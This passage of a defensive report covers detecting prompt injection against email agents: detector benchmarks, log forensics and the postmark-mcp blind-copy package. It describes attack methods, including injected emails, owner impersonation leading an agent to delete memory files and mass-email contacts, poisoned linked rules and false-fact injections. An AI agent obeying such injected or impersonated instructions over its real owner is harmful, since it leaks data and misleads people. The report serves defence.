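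Even the right recipient may get more than the task requires. In a typical scenario in the AgentLeak benchmark, the agent has access to 29 sensitive fields but needs only three. An agent booking a medical appointment needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. A detector that flags unneeded data would also catch the bank details in the sales report, because the managers don't need them. For the benchmark, two experts in each domain decided which data each task required. In a working mailbox nobody has made that decision, so the detector has to infer what is necessary from the user's request.

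## How can a detector tell whether the user asked for the message?

An agent's software can compare each proposed tool call with what the user typed. If the user asked only for a summary, an outgoing email is suspicious even when the recipient is familiar and the text contains nothing that DLP software would flag. This check is especially useful against prompt injection because an attacker can reword an injected instruction but can't change the user's request.

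### Comparing the request with the tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to "summarise today's mail". One of the day's messages is from an unknown sender, who claims that the company's auditors need the March supply contract and gives the address files@audit-desk.example. The agent finds the contract in an older email and proposes a tool call to send it there. A detector can split this call into three parts and look for where each first appeared.

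| Part of the tool call | Where it first appeared | Does the request cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Action: send an email | The stranger's message | No, a summary needs no outgoing mail |
| Recipient: files@audit-desk.example | The stranger's message | No |
| Content: the March contract | An older email, which the stranger's message mentioned | No, the user asked about today's mail |

The clearest mismatch is that the agent sends an email when the user's request doesn't call for one. A simple rule could catch this by holding every such email.

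Many requests do call for a message, and then the recipient matters more. If the user writes "email Priya the March contract", the action and content match the request, so only an address other than Priya's would be suspicious. But users also leave details for the agent to find. If the user writes "send the contract to the address the auditors gave us", the correct address comes from an incoming email. The origin of the content is even weaker evidence, because most honest replies and summaries repeat something from incoming mail. A detector therefore has to judge both where a detail came from and whether the request left it for the agent to find.

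*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes a related check that runs before the agent acts on an email. The software gives the email to a language model and checks whether the model tries to call another tool. If it does, the software rejects the email or has the model remove the passages that prompted the call. Otherwise, the agent receives the email. This works well for summaries, which shouldn't trigger any further action, but it would cause false alarms when the user has told the agent to handle requests in the email, such as confirming a meeting.

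### The LLMail-Inject challenge

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants tried to hijack a simulated email assistant. The contest ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025 and drew 461,640 submissions. Each participant wrote an email to the assistant's user, who was also simulated. The user then asked the assistant to summarise recent mail or answer a question about a topic such as a project. To win, the participant had to get the email past a defence and make the assistant send specified text to a specified address. In the hardest scenario, the text had to include a profit forecast from another email. Participants knew how the defences worked and received feedback after every attempt.

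The contest recorded how far each attempt got. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, turned these records into six yes-or-no labels. The shares below cover the 370,724 submissions in the first phase. Those for destination and content are calculated from rounded counts.

| Label | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| Email retrieved | The assistant's search returned the attacker's email | 97.7% |
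| Defence bypassed | The defence didn't flag the email | 50.6% |
| Tool called | The assistant tried to send an email | 11.1% |
| Destination correct | The call contained the attacker's chosen address | 9.4% |
| Content correct | The call contained the attacker's chosen text | at least 6.6% |
| Full success | All of the above | 0.8% |

The contest recorded tool calls even for emails that a defence had flagged. About 19% of flagged emails led to a tool call, compared with 4% of unflagged emails. This suggests that disguising an instruction well enough to avoid detection also makes the assistant less likely to follow it.

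The user didn't ask the assistant to send anything in any of the scenarios, so a rule against unrequested sending would have stopped every attack, however the participant worded it. The contest didn't test such a rule, and its results can't show how well one would handle harder cases, such as when a user wants an email sent and an attacker changes only the recipient.

### Screening mail before the agent reads it

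Most of the contest's defences judged the incoming email instead. Spotting an attack this way is difficult because ordinary office mail is full of instructions. One successful attack was a note from a supposed colleague who asked for a forgotten confirmation email, complained about the boss and promised pizza and beer.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the detectors on every attack that had led to a tool call and on 1,000 harmless emails from the Enron corpus.

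| Detector | Recall, first phase | Recall, second phase | False positive rate, Enron |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text classifiers | 60.4–67.8% | 42.5–48.7% | 0% |
| TaskTracker | 76.1–94.9% | 89.6–99.8% | 4.0–5.7% |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |

TaskTracker compares a language model's internal activity before and after the model reads the mail, looking for signs that its task has changed. This indirectly checks whether the user asked for the message. For both TaskTracker and the text classifiers, the recall and false positive figures may come from different thresholds, so the two columns are best read separately.

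The judge missed very few attacks, but its 5% false positive rate is high for a busy mailbox. With 20 attacks among 10,000 harmless emails, it would flag nearly all the attacks and about 500 harmless emails, for a precision of about 4%. Teams that eventually beat the judge needed 506 submissions on average before their first success, compared with 89 for the text classifier. In a real mailbox, hundreds of failed attempts would also be a warning sign.

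Darktrace, which sells email security, tested its own product on one malicious email, as described in *Testing a Prompt injection Attack Against an Enterprise AI Agent* (Loregian, 2026). The email hid instructions in white text and came from a free webmail account. The product gave the email an anomaly score of 93 out of 100 and moved it to the junk folder, where an agent reading the inbox wouldn't find it. It based its alert on text that resembled instructions for a machine, a sender unknown to the recipient, and a mention of payment information.

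This is weak evidence of how well the product works in general. Loregian calls the attack "very basic", and a test on a single malicious email can't measure the false positive rate. The test also doesn't show that the customer's agent would have obeyed the instructions.

An attacker who writes from a trusted account would remove most clues about the sender. In *ClawSafety*, where malicious emails appeared to come from trusted senders, 45% of email attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% against GPT-5.1, both running in the OpenClaw framework. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose to 62.5% in another framework, Nanobot, so an operator can't infer an agent's resistance from the model alone.

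### Adding the user's request to an email detector

Hashmi and colleagues built a detector that examines the user's request as well as the incoming email. It has six components:

1. A text classifier scores words, word pairs and character sequences, giving more weight to those that are rare in other texts.
2. Stage verifiers predict whether the email will get past a defence, trigger a tool call, and produce the attacker's chosen destination and content.
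3. A selection step can reduce or remove the influence of a further verifier, which predicts full success, because successful examples are so rare that its scores are unreliable.
4. Request-and-action checks look for conflicts between the request and the email, such as a new recipient or an action that the user didn't ask for.
5. Fixed rules look for attempts to override instructions, mentions of tool actions and disguised text.
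6. A logistic regression combines the results into one risk score.

The researchers set two thresholds for this score. The review threshold, meant for choosing emails that a person should check, gave the highest F1 (a combination of precision and recall) on validation data. The strict threshold, meant for blocking an action or asking the user to confirm it, kept false alarms low on harmless examples.

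At the strict threshold, the detector's mean F1 across five benchmarks was 0.406, which is low in absolute terms but higher than the 0.216 scored by ProtectAI v2, the best of five existing detectors. Some of this advantage probably came from training, because the researchers trained their detector on other examples from two of the test datasets but ran the existing detectors without further training.

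Comparing versions of the same detector is more informative because it shows which components helped. BIPIA is a benchmark of malicious instructions in emails, web pages, tables and other material. NotInject contains harmless text with words common in attacks. All the results below use the strict threshold.

| Version | Mean F1 | F1 on BIPIA | False positive rate on NotInject |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
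| Text and rules | 0.281 | 0.182 | 0.88% |
| With all stage verifiers | 0.348 | 0.183 | 1.77% |
| Request-and-action checks, no stage verifiers | 0.386 | 0.735 | 0.88% |
| Request-and-action checks and all stage verifiers | 0.406 | 0.732 | 2.06% |

On BIPIA, the request-and-action checks scored four times as high as text and rules, with the same false positive rate on NotInject. The stage verifiers are the paper's main idea, but adding them to the request-and-action checks raised mean F1 only from 0.386 to 0.406. That gain is smaller than the score's standard deviation across three data splits, which was 0.057.

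The request-and-action checks also depended less on particular words. When the researchers replaced the target address, the tool's name and the word "confirmation" in 500 attacks, recall fell only from 92.8% to 91.6% for a version with the checks, but from 82.4% to 55.4% for text and rules. An attacker who knows how the model weighs each word can still lower an email's risk score by repeating words such as "please" and "minutes".

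At the strict threshold, the detector caught only 2.33% of the 1,272 attacks in an NVIDIA benchmark that covers nine domains and 40 target tools. Using only text and rules, it caught 4.01%. The request-and-action checks look mainly for signs of unwanted email, so they may not transfer to attacks on other tools. At the review threshold, the detector caught every NVIDIA attack, but it also flagged 27.7% of the harmless NotInject examples.

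A general-purpose language model did better on average than Hashmi and colleagues' detector. They asked GPT-4.1 mini to estimate the probability of an attack without giving it any examples (zero-shot). At its default threshold, it caught 75.2% of the NVIDIA attacks and reached an F1 of 0.919 on LLMail-Inject, compared with 0.665 for their detector. Their detector did better on BIPIA, and it can run locally without calling a language model for each email. GPT-4.1 mini is a small, older model, so a current one might widen the gap. They leave testing their detector in a live email agent to future work.

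### Is the destination easier to predict than the tool call?

The stage verifiers did much worse on later attacks. When Hashmi and colleagues split the data at random, F1 for predicting a tool call was 0.527. When they trained on the contest's first phase and tested on its second, it fell to 0.077, and F1 for full success fell from 0.167 to zero. Choosing the best threshold using the second-phase labels would have raised these scores to only 0.137 and 0.024. The organisers had strengthened the defences between the phases, so the second-phase test measured how well a detector trained on old attacks handled new attacks against a different system, which a random split does not measure.

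Among submissions that had already led to a tool call, predicting whether the destination was the attacker's chosen address seemed to work, with an F1 of 0.939 in the second phase. The researchers conclude that the later stages are easier to predict.

However, that score may largely reflect how common correct destinations were. In the first phase, about 34,700 of 41,200 tool calls had the attacker's address, a share p of roughly 84%. A program that always answered "yes" would have a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 would be

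2p / (1 + p) = 1.68 / 1.84 ≈ 0.91

If the share was similar in the second phase, the trained verifier was only slightly better than this.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't reward always giving the more common answer. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For the destination, AUC in the second phase was only 0.625. For predicting whether an email that had passed the defence would trigger a tool call, AUC was 0.704, even though F1 was 0.053. By this measure, the verifier was better at predicting tool calls, which the researchers describe as the harder task.

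A monitor in a working agent can read the destination address in the tool call, so it doesn't need to predict it. That is a good reason to follow the researchers' advice to check tool arguments, but the score of 0.939 adds little support for it.

### False alarms on harmless text about security

Before the researchers trained their text detector on harmless text that resembles attacks, it wrongly flagged 65.2% of the 339 harmless examples in NotInject. Many harmless messages use words that also appear in attacks, such as "ignore" and "cancel". An IT department's warning about prompt injection might even quote a complete attack.

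Adding some NotInject examples to the training data cut the false positive rate to 0.6% on examples held back for testing. F1 on BIPIA fell only slightly, from 0.770 to 0.730. Raising the threshold without new training reduced detection much more. With the threshold set to bring the false positive rate down to about 5%, a detector trained on LLMail-Inject caught only 36.9% of BIPIA attacks.

The 0.6% figure may be too low for real mail, because the training and test examples came from the same small collection. In a sample of false alarms the researchers examined, 30% were harmless technical instructions and 26% were discussions of security or software platforms. An organisation that writes a lot of such mail should add its own false alarms to the training data.

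### Checking each action

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) describes a three-layer detector that judges the agent's proposed actions as well as the text it has read. First, a classifier trained on earlier runs uses the order of tool calls and the source of each value to allow the action, block it or mark it as uncertain. The second layer allows an uncertain action if its recipients, account numbers and similar values are on a list from earlier legitimate runs or come from a trusted source. A language model decides the remaining cases by comparing the action with the user's request and short extracts from the material the agent read.

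Suppose the user writes "pay the bill from bills.txt" and the file contains a new account number. The classifier is uncertain because the number comes from outside material and isn't on the list. The language model can allow the payment because the user asked for it. But it should block the payment if the number comes from an added instruction to use a different account.

Across seven types of agent, the system blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs, with only 3.1% of decisions reaching the language model. It did better than this average on a group of five types that included the email and office agent, blocking 95.8% to 99.7% of attacks and allowing 97.0% to 99.4% of legitimate runs. With 20 attacks among 10,000 legitimate runs, about 6% to 25% of the runs it blocked would be attacks.

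The results for email are less certain than those for some other agents because they rest on only 95 successful attacks. The researchers replayed recorded runs and reused injected tasks from two existing benchmarks, so attackers could not adapt. The system also did worse where legitimate values often came from outside material, allowing between 91.8% and 93.7% of legitimate runs by the shopping and GitHub agents. A customer-support agent that takes most of its details from incoming mail could have a similar problem.

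Other action-checking systems, such as CaMeL, work out the permitted steps in advance. CaMeL derives the expected actions and flow of data from the user's request. Sequeira and colleagues, who are promoting a rival system, report that CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks in tests on another benchmark. The difficulty is real, because a request like "Deal with today's mail" doesn't contain enough information to plan every step before the agent reads the messages.

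Benchmarks can also make a defence look better than it is on email tasks. In a preliminary test for *AutoDojo* (2026), agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of AgentDojo's workspace cases, which cover email and other office work. An attack that fails because the agent can't complete either task is not evidence that the defence works. Sequeira and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only attacks that had succeeded without the defence and legitimate tasks that the agent had completed.

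An attacker can make an action look legitimate by changing a fact instead of giving an order. Agent-Sentry's language model looks for commands or claims of authority in text that should only describe something. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this check won't reliably stop a realistic fake invoice with the attacker's account number. *ClawSafety* found a similar weakness in tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on malicious web pages. The agent checked other sources when a page gave it commands, but statements of fact got past its defences. An email saying "our accounts address is now accounts@new-billing.example" may therefore be harder to catch than one that orders the agent to send a file there. If the user has asked the agent to email the accounts team, the action matches the request, and only a check on the new address would reveal the problem.

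### Who counts as the user?

An agent may receive messages from its owner, colleagues and strangers. An action can match a request perfectly even though the requester had no right to make it.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues found that agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, provided the requests didn't look harmful. One agent, Ash, gave an outsider its list of 124 emails, as he had asked. A detector would have found a mismatch by comparing this action with the owner's instructions, but not by comparing it with the outsider's request.

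The detector needs a reliable way to identify the owner. A researcher impersonated Chris, the owner of an AI agent called Ash, by changing their Discord display name to "Chris". In the channel they had already been using, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier attempt, so it accepted the name and followed instructions to delete its memory files and change who had administrative access.

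Another researcher used the same method to send mass email. Posing as Chris, she told Ash about an invented emergency, accused a named person of planning harm, and asked it to notify all its contacts. Ash emailed its whole mailing list and others, and within minutes people were asking the researchers about the message. A request-and-action check would have passed these emails, because the supposed owner had asked for them. A check of the account's permanent ID would have shown that she was not Chris.

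Instructions in an agent's memory can also come from outsiders. One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for a Discord server and to save a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the linked web page, and later added "holidays" with special rules, including one on which Ash could send professional emails on request without permission. Ash initially refused to follow the holiday rules about half the time, but eventually complied in every case after the researcher reworded them. A detector that treats everything in the agent's memory as the owner's wishes would accept these rules. It should treat a linked page as untrusted unless only the owner can edit it.

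Shapira and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a consistent picture of whom the agent serves and what it owes everyone else. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever made the most urgent, recent or coercive demands. The researchers let several people use one agent, against OpenClaw's advice, and their case studies don't show how often such failures would occur in ordinary use.

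A practical solution is to attach a verified identity to each request and give different people different permissions. A customer could ask for a reply about their own order, while only the owner could ask the agent to write to someone else. Passing DMARC isn't enough to verify who sent an emailed request, because DMARC authenticates the sender's domain and not the individual. A request to send out sensitive files should therefore also need confirmation through an account or device that the agent can't control.

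### When the operator asked for it

Checking whether a message matches the user's request can't catch abuse that the user asked for, such as when an operator tells its agent to email 5,000 bought addresses or an employee tells one to send a customer list to a competitor. A separate rule could still prohibit such requests, but a malicious operator who controls the agent's software can remove it.

A broad goal causes a milder version of this problem. The organisers of AI Village asked their agents to perform acts of kindness, without asking for email or ruling it out. A detector could reasonably have classified the thank-you messages as requested or unrequested. Once the organisers banned unsolicited email, any further message to a stranger would clearly have gone against their instructions. An honest operator can therefore make request checks more useful by stating in advance whom the agent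 may contact and why.

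## What do mail logs and agent logs show when they are compared?

An agent's log records what the agent tried to send, and a mail server's log records what the server sent. If the two differ, a tool may have changed the message on the way, or someone may have sent mail without using the agent. If the agent followed an injected instruction, the logs will match, so an investigator also has to look at what the agent read before it sent the message.

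### The records an investigator needs

Investigators need six records to reconstruct one message: the user's request, the content the agent read, its tool calls, the message the tool handed to the mail service, the server's recipient list, and any changes to mailbox rules, which are standing instructions to move, delete or forward mail.

Microsoft and Google keep some of these for their own products. Microsoft's include Copilot, an AI assistant, and Agent 365, a system for managing agents. Google's include Gemini, also an AI assistant, and Workspace Studio, which lets users build automated sequences of steps called flows.

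| Record | Microsoft 365 | Google Workspace |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | IDs of Copilot prompts; the text is in the user's mailbox | Type of Gemini action, such as summarising a thread |
| Content read | Access to mail, plus the emails and files Copilot opened | Gmail messages that Gemini accessed |
| Tool calls | Interactions with tools, for agents in Agent 365 | Each step of a Studio flow |
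| Message sent | Time, subject and size | Time, subject, attachment names and hashes |
| Recipients | Addresses in the record of the send | Envelope address |
| Rule changes | Rules added, removed or changed | No field listed for Gmail's log |

By default, Microsoft audits mailboxes in every organisation and logs access to mail, deletions and changes to inbox rules, but not the opening of attachments or searches in Outlook. Microsoft (2024) announced that it was adding mail access and the owner's sent messages to the defaults for standard licences. Administrators who had customised a mailbox's audit settings must add these events by hand, so some mailboxes may not log them.

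The records last 90 days by default. An administrator can also exempt a user from mailbox auditing, so a missing record doesn't prove that nothing happened.

Microsoft also logs Copilot activity automatically wherever auditing is on. Each record lists the emails and files that Copilot opened for a prompt and can flag a suspected prompt injection in any of them. Logs for AI applications from other companies cost extra.

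More recently, Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) introduced an event for each Gmail message that Gemini accesses on a user's behalf. Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* lists fields for the user, the application and the type of action, but none for the prompt text. An investigator could therefore learn that Gemini summarised a thread, but not what the user had asked for.

An operator that runs its own agent, for example on OpenClaw, has to log the request and the tool calls itself.

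### Can an investigator tell an agent from a person?

Microsoft's mailbox log classifies access as owner, delegate or administrator and has no type for agents, though some newer records include an agent ID. In a May 2026 test described in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber had an agent email a supposed invoice to an outside address on his behalf. The record of that email had his address in the user field and the agent's ID in a separate field. It also listed the recipient and showed that the agent had not saved a copy to Sent Items, so checking that folder would not have revealed the email.

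Graeber needed three records to explain the email. The first contained a network address that belonged to Microsoft, so he used a token ID and a request ID to find the matching entry in the log of Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to reach Microsoft 365. That entry contained the real network address. A sign-in record with the same token ID contained the agent's name, Agent001, and its permissions. No single field showed that the agent was acting for a person, so Graeber had to infer this from a combination of two others. He knew what to look for because he had built the scenario himself, but an investigator would face thousands of emails without that knowledge.

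An agent with its own account is easier to track. Microsoft automatically audits each agent in Agent 365, and administrators search for its activity the same way they search for a user's.

Google's *Gmail log events* describes a field that records whether an agent took an action, along with fields for the agent's ID and name. Gmail's message delivery events don't support these fields, so an investigator would probably have to use the message ID to connect a delivery to the agent responsible for it.

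The agent fields also miss some automated mail. According to Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026), Workspace Studio flows could originally draft emails but not send them. Google began adding the ability to send in August 2026, and Gmail's log identifies the flow only if the user created it after the change. Google's *Workspace Studio log events* says that when a flow acts in another Google service, that service logs the flow's owner as the actor. But the Studio log records when each step started and ended, so an investigator can look for a Gmail step that ran when the email was sent.

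Third-party agents usually connect to a mailbox through OAuth, which lets a user give a program access without sharing a password. Gmail's log can include the OAuth client ID, which identifies the program. An agent that clicks through webmail in the user's own browser would probably be indistinguishable from the user.

### The postmark-mcp case

The best-known case of a tampered email tool shows why the mail server's recipient list matters. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI agents to tools, which are provided by programs called MCP servers. Postmark, an email delivery service, publishes an MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025 someone copied its code and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Postmark told The Hacker News that it had no involvement with the package.

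According to Koi, a security company, the first fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put an address at giftshop.club in the Bcc field of every email. The main recipient got the message but couldn't see the extra address. The agent got the usual confirmation, which showed no sign of a problem to the model or its user.

Koi's researchers found the extra line by reading the package's code, not mail logs. They examined version 1.0.16 after Koi's automated "risk engine", which monitors software packages, flagged a suspicious change in its behaviour. Koi doesn't explain how the engine scores changes. It claims that no traditional security tool would have flagged this change, but Koi sells the engine, and anyone who compared the package with Postmark's official code could have seen the added line.

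When Koi contacted the developer, he didn't reply, but he deleted the package from npm. This prevented new downloads, but existing installations still worked and would have kept blind-copying emails until someone removed them.

The scale of the theft is unknown. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. Koi's figure of 300 organisations is a guess, based on 1,500 downloads a week and the assumption that 20% were in active use. Koi then assumed 10 to 50 emails a day from each organisation, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. But one organisation can download a package many times, and some downloads may have been clean versions. Neither account identifies a victim.

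Koi also describes the package as a tool that earned trust over months before turning malicious, but The Hacker News reports that it was first uploaded on 15 September and that the malicious version followed on 17 September. If those dates are right, the package had only two days to build a reputation, and a rule against installing newly published packages might have stopped it.

### Comparing the tool call with what was sent

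Suppose an agent with the malicious version emails an invoice to Priya. The tool call lists only Priya, so a check on the call would find a known recipient and a message that the user requested. The mail server's list has two recipients. If T is the set of recipients in the tool call, E is the set in the server's envelope and A is the set of additions that the operator has approved, the unexplained recipients are

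X = E \ (T ∪ A)

Here E contains Priya and the giftshop.club address, T contains only Priya, and X contains only the giftshop.club address. Any address in X should trigger an alert, even if the message looks harmless.

The approved set is needed because some organisations blind-copy every email to an archive or a sales database. The detector should also expand mailing lists and aliases before it compares the sets. With these adjustments, false alarms should be rare, but nobody appears to have measured their rate.

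The server's list of recipients has to come from a source the tool can't alter, because a tampered tool can report success and return a false list to the agent. An organisation that sends through Postmark would need Postmark's delivery records, because the mail doesn't pass through the organisation's Gmail or Exchange server. Koi advised users of the package to search their email logs for blind copies to giftshop.club.

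A detector at the mail service could have caught the theft without the agent's log. The giftshop.club address was presumably new to each account, so checking the envelope for new recipients would have flagged the first stolen email. After that, the address would have appeared on every message regardless of the main recipient, which doesn't happen with ordinary correspondents.

To compare the logs, the detector also has to match each call to the right message. A shared message ID makes this easy. Without one, the detector can match by time, subject and main recipient, but this becomes unreliable when an agent sends many similar emails a minute.

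| Agent's log | Mail server's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Priya | Message to Priya | Normal sending, or an injected instruction that the agent followed |
| Call to Priya | Message to Priya and a stranger | Tampered tool, mailing list or archive copy |
| No call | Message to a stranger | Hijacked account, forwarding rule, or the user writing by hand |
| Call to Priya | No message | Failed or delayed delivery, or a tool that used another mail service |

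The third row is common when a person and an agent share a mailbox, because the person also sends mail. If the agent has its own address, every message should have a matching call. A message without one is strong evidence that someone or something else is using the account.

Investigators can compare content the same way. Gmail's log includes a hash of each attachment, so they can check whether the file sent was identical to the one the agent attached. This check wouldn't detect a tool that uploads a copy of the email directly to a website, because that copy never passes through a mail server.

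### Reading a stranger's email, then sending a file

Even when the two logs match, the order of events can suggest a prompt injection. In the invented runs below, one user asked the agent to summarize the day's mail, and the other asked it to answer billing questions.

| Time | Theft | Harmless task |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Reads an email from a stranger | Reads an email from a customer who wants her March invoice |
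| 09:14:09 | Opens the staff salary file | Opens the March invoice |
| 09:14:15 | Emails the salary file to the stranger | Emails the invoice to the customer |

In both runs, the agent reads untrusted content, opens a private file and writes to an outsider, all within 13 seconds. A detector that looks only for this sequence would flag both. If the billing agent sends 200 invoices a day, the detector would raise 4,000 alerts in a month of 20 working days. If only one of those alerts were a real theft, the detector's precision would be about 0.025%.

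Comparing each email with the user's request would show that the user had authorized sending the invoice but not the salary file. But many users give broader instructions, such as "deal with today's mail", which could cover either one.

The detector also needs a time limit, because an agent that works through an inbox all day has almost always read something from an outsider earlier. A ten-minute limit would catch the theft above but miss an attack that makes the agent save an instruction and follow it the next day. A one-day limit would flag nearly every outgoing file.

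Events from different logs can also appear in the wrong order. In Graeber's test, the agent signed in at 15:26:45 and the email left at 15:27:05, but the sign-in record had a second, later log timestamp of 15:28:55. A detector that sorted by that timestamp would place the sign-in after the email. Detectors should sort by when each event happened, and wait a few minutes for late records before treating one as missing.

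### Following the data with provenance labels

Provenance is the record of the sources of a message's content. A detector with this record can check whether a private file went into an email, instead of treating every file the agent opened as a possible leak.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that attaches two kinds of label to an agent's data and updates them as the agent works. An integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source. A confidentiality label restricts where the data can go, for example by listing who may read it. When an agent combines several sources, the result has to inherit the strictest limits of all of them. If R(s) is the set of people allowed to read source s, then a message m made from sources s₁ to sₙ may go only to

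R(m) = R(s₁) ∩ R(s₂) ∩ … ∩ R(sₙ)

and the software blocks or flags the email if any recipient is outside R(m).

In the theft above, only certain staff may read the salary file, so the stranger isn't in R(m). In the harmless task, the customer may read both her own email and invoice, so the message can be sent. The confidentiality labels distinguish two runs whose sequences of events looked identical.

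Integrity labels alone wouldn't have done so, because the recipient's address came from an incoming email in both cases. A rule against sending mail to addresses from untrusted sources would have blocked the customer's invoice too.

Another difficulty is that the untrusted label spreads. Once the model has read a stranger's email, anything it writes might reflect that email, so the software has to treat all of it as untrusted. FIDES reduces this by storing some untrusted content in a variable that the model can refer to without seeing its contents, so the rest of the agent's work keeps its trusted label. This works for tasks such as filing an email, but not for answering a question in one, because the model would have to read the question.

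Labelling also takes work before the system can run. The AgentDojo benchmark had no labels, so the FIDES researchers inferred confidentiality labels from the task descriptions. A company would have to decide who may read each file and keep those decisions up to date. If someone labels the March invoice "staff only", the detector will raise a false alarm when the customer gets it.

Existing office software offers only part of this. Microsoft warns that new content created by agents in Agent 365 doesn't inherit the sensitivity labels of its sources.

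Controls on data flow can also keep agents from completing tasks, as CaMeL's failure on open-ended requests in a rival's test suggests. This should happen much less often with tasks that follow a fixed sequence of steps, such as sending the same report each week.

Provenance labels wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp if the software checked only the tool call. Priya was allowed to read her invoice, and postmark-mcp added the blind copy after the check. The software would have to apply the same rule to the server's recipient list, though by then the email might already have been sent.

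### Mailbox rules and deleted messages

A thief with access to a mailbox can set up a forwarding rule once and receive copies of new mail indefinitely. The forwarding requires no further tool calls from the agent, so the call that created the rule may be the only sign of the theft in the agent's log.

Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* describes a controlled test from 2026, not a breach. The company's staff played attackers who had taken over an employee's account and then the chief executive's, and they used Copilot for much of the work. Their actions would have left three kinds of trace:

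- In both accounts, a rule moved sign-in notifications to Deleted Items, so the owner wouldn't see a warning about an unfamiliar login.
- In the chief executive's account, a rule forwarded new messages from the finance team to an outside address and hid them from the owner.
- At the end, the attackers used Copilot to find the messages about the fraud and deleted them.

Microsoft's default mailbox log records rule changes and deletions, so an investigator should be able to find all three of the attackers' steps there. This is an inference, because Barracuda published the steps but not the resulting log entries. Barracuda also sells a service that looks for such changes. The test included no harmless mailboxes, so it can't be used to estimate false alarms.

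The details of a mailbox rule are more informative than the fact that it changed. People often have a good reason to move newsletters to a folder or forward mail to a colleague during a holiday, but few have a reason to delete security alerts automatically, or to send one department's replies to an outside address and keep them out of their own inbox. So a detector should check which messages the rule matches, where it sends them and whether the mailbox owner can still see them.

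Deletions are weaker evidence, since tidying an inbox is a common job for an agent. They are more suspicious when they remove a sign-in warning or a message the agent has just sent. Investigators may need to act quickly in Gmail, because Google limits log searches to data in messages that have not been deleted from Trash.

A slow check of the logs is more useful the longer an attacker stays in the account. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (Shah, Ho and colleagues, 2020) studied 159 hijacked accounts at 111 organisations, using Microsoft audit logs from August 2019 to January 2020. It compared the location and device of each login with those of the account's earlier logins. Attackers were active for at least a day in 51% of the accounts and at least a week in 37%. In 78% of the accounts, attackers used only email applications.

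These durations are minimums because they run from the first login the researchers attributed to an attacker to the last. The method had a precision of 94% and a false positive rate of 11% on a hand-checked sample of 20 accounts. It could miss attackers who logged in from the account owner's region, and the researchers found signs that some had done so.

Of 11 accounts that sent malicious email, seven had a gap of about three days between the attacker's first login and the first phishing message. A daily review of logins could have given the affected organisations time to respond. Barracuda argues that an attacker with an AI assistant may need less time, but its demonstration didn't compare the speed of attacks with and without Copilot.

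Shah and colleagues didn't measure how often attackers changed mailbox rules, so their study can't show how many hijackings a rule check would catch. Their login method may also work poorly for agents, because an agent on a cloud server can log in from any place where the provider has a data centre. A new location may mean only that the provider moved the agent to another data centre.

In one study, researchers found no case in which an attacker used OAuth to give a new program access to an email account, and they concluded that such grants were a poor signal of an attack. That finding predates email agents, which often depend on these grants. A new grant with permission to read and send mail now deserves a check, although most will come from users trying out an agent.

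### Finding agents that could send data out

Administrators can also search for risky agents before anything goes wrong. Microsoft (2026) lists ten common configuration mistakes in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents with little code, and provides database searches, called hunting queries, to find them. Two of the queries concern email.

One query in the *Copilot Studio AI Agents* set finds agents configured to send mail outside the organisation's domains. The recommended follow-up is to ask the agent's owner whether it needs to do this. A support agent usually does, but one that books meeting rooms probably doesn't.

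The other query looks for agents that let the model fill in the details of an email. As published under the title *Copilot Studio AI Agents*, it works as follows:

1. Take the latest entry for each agent in Microsoft's inventory and drop deleted agents.
2. Keep agents in which a language model decides which tools to use.
3. List each agent's tools and keep those that send email through Outlook.
4. Report any email tool with no preset inputs.

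If the builder has set no inputs, the model chooses the recipient, subject and text when the agent runs. An injected instruction could then supply all three. The query would probably miss an agent that has a fixed subject line but lets the model choose the recipient, because that agent's list of inputs wouldn't be empty.

Maester's *AI agents should not send email with AI-controlled inputs*, part of a suite of automated security tests, covers any agent in which AI-generated content can influence an email's recipient, subject or body. It rates the problem as high severity. Maester recommends removing email tools from agents that don't need them and restricting the others to a fixed list of recipients.

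These searches check agents' settings but not the messages they send, so they can find risky configurations but can't show whether an agent has been misused. Microsoft's two queries also wouldn't find an OpenClaw agent on an employee's laptop, because they search only the inventory of agents that Microsoft keeps.

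## How can signals be combined without flooding reviewers with false alarms?

Nearly every signal of misuse also appears in harmless mail, which is far more common. Combining signals can cut alerts to a number reviewers can check, provided the signals are independent. Weak evidence should also trigger a response that doesn't interrupt anyone.

### Why a 1% false positive rate is too high

Suppose an organisation's agents send 1,000,000 messages, of which 20 are harmful. The table compares two invented detectors, both with 90% recall.

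| | False positive rate of 1% | Four false positives per million |
|---|---:|---:|
| True alarms | 18 | 18 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 4 |
| Precision | 0.2% | 82% |

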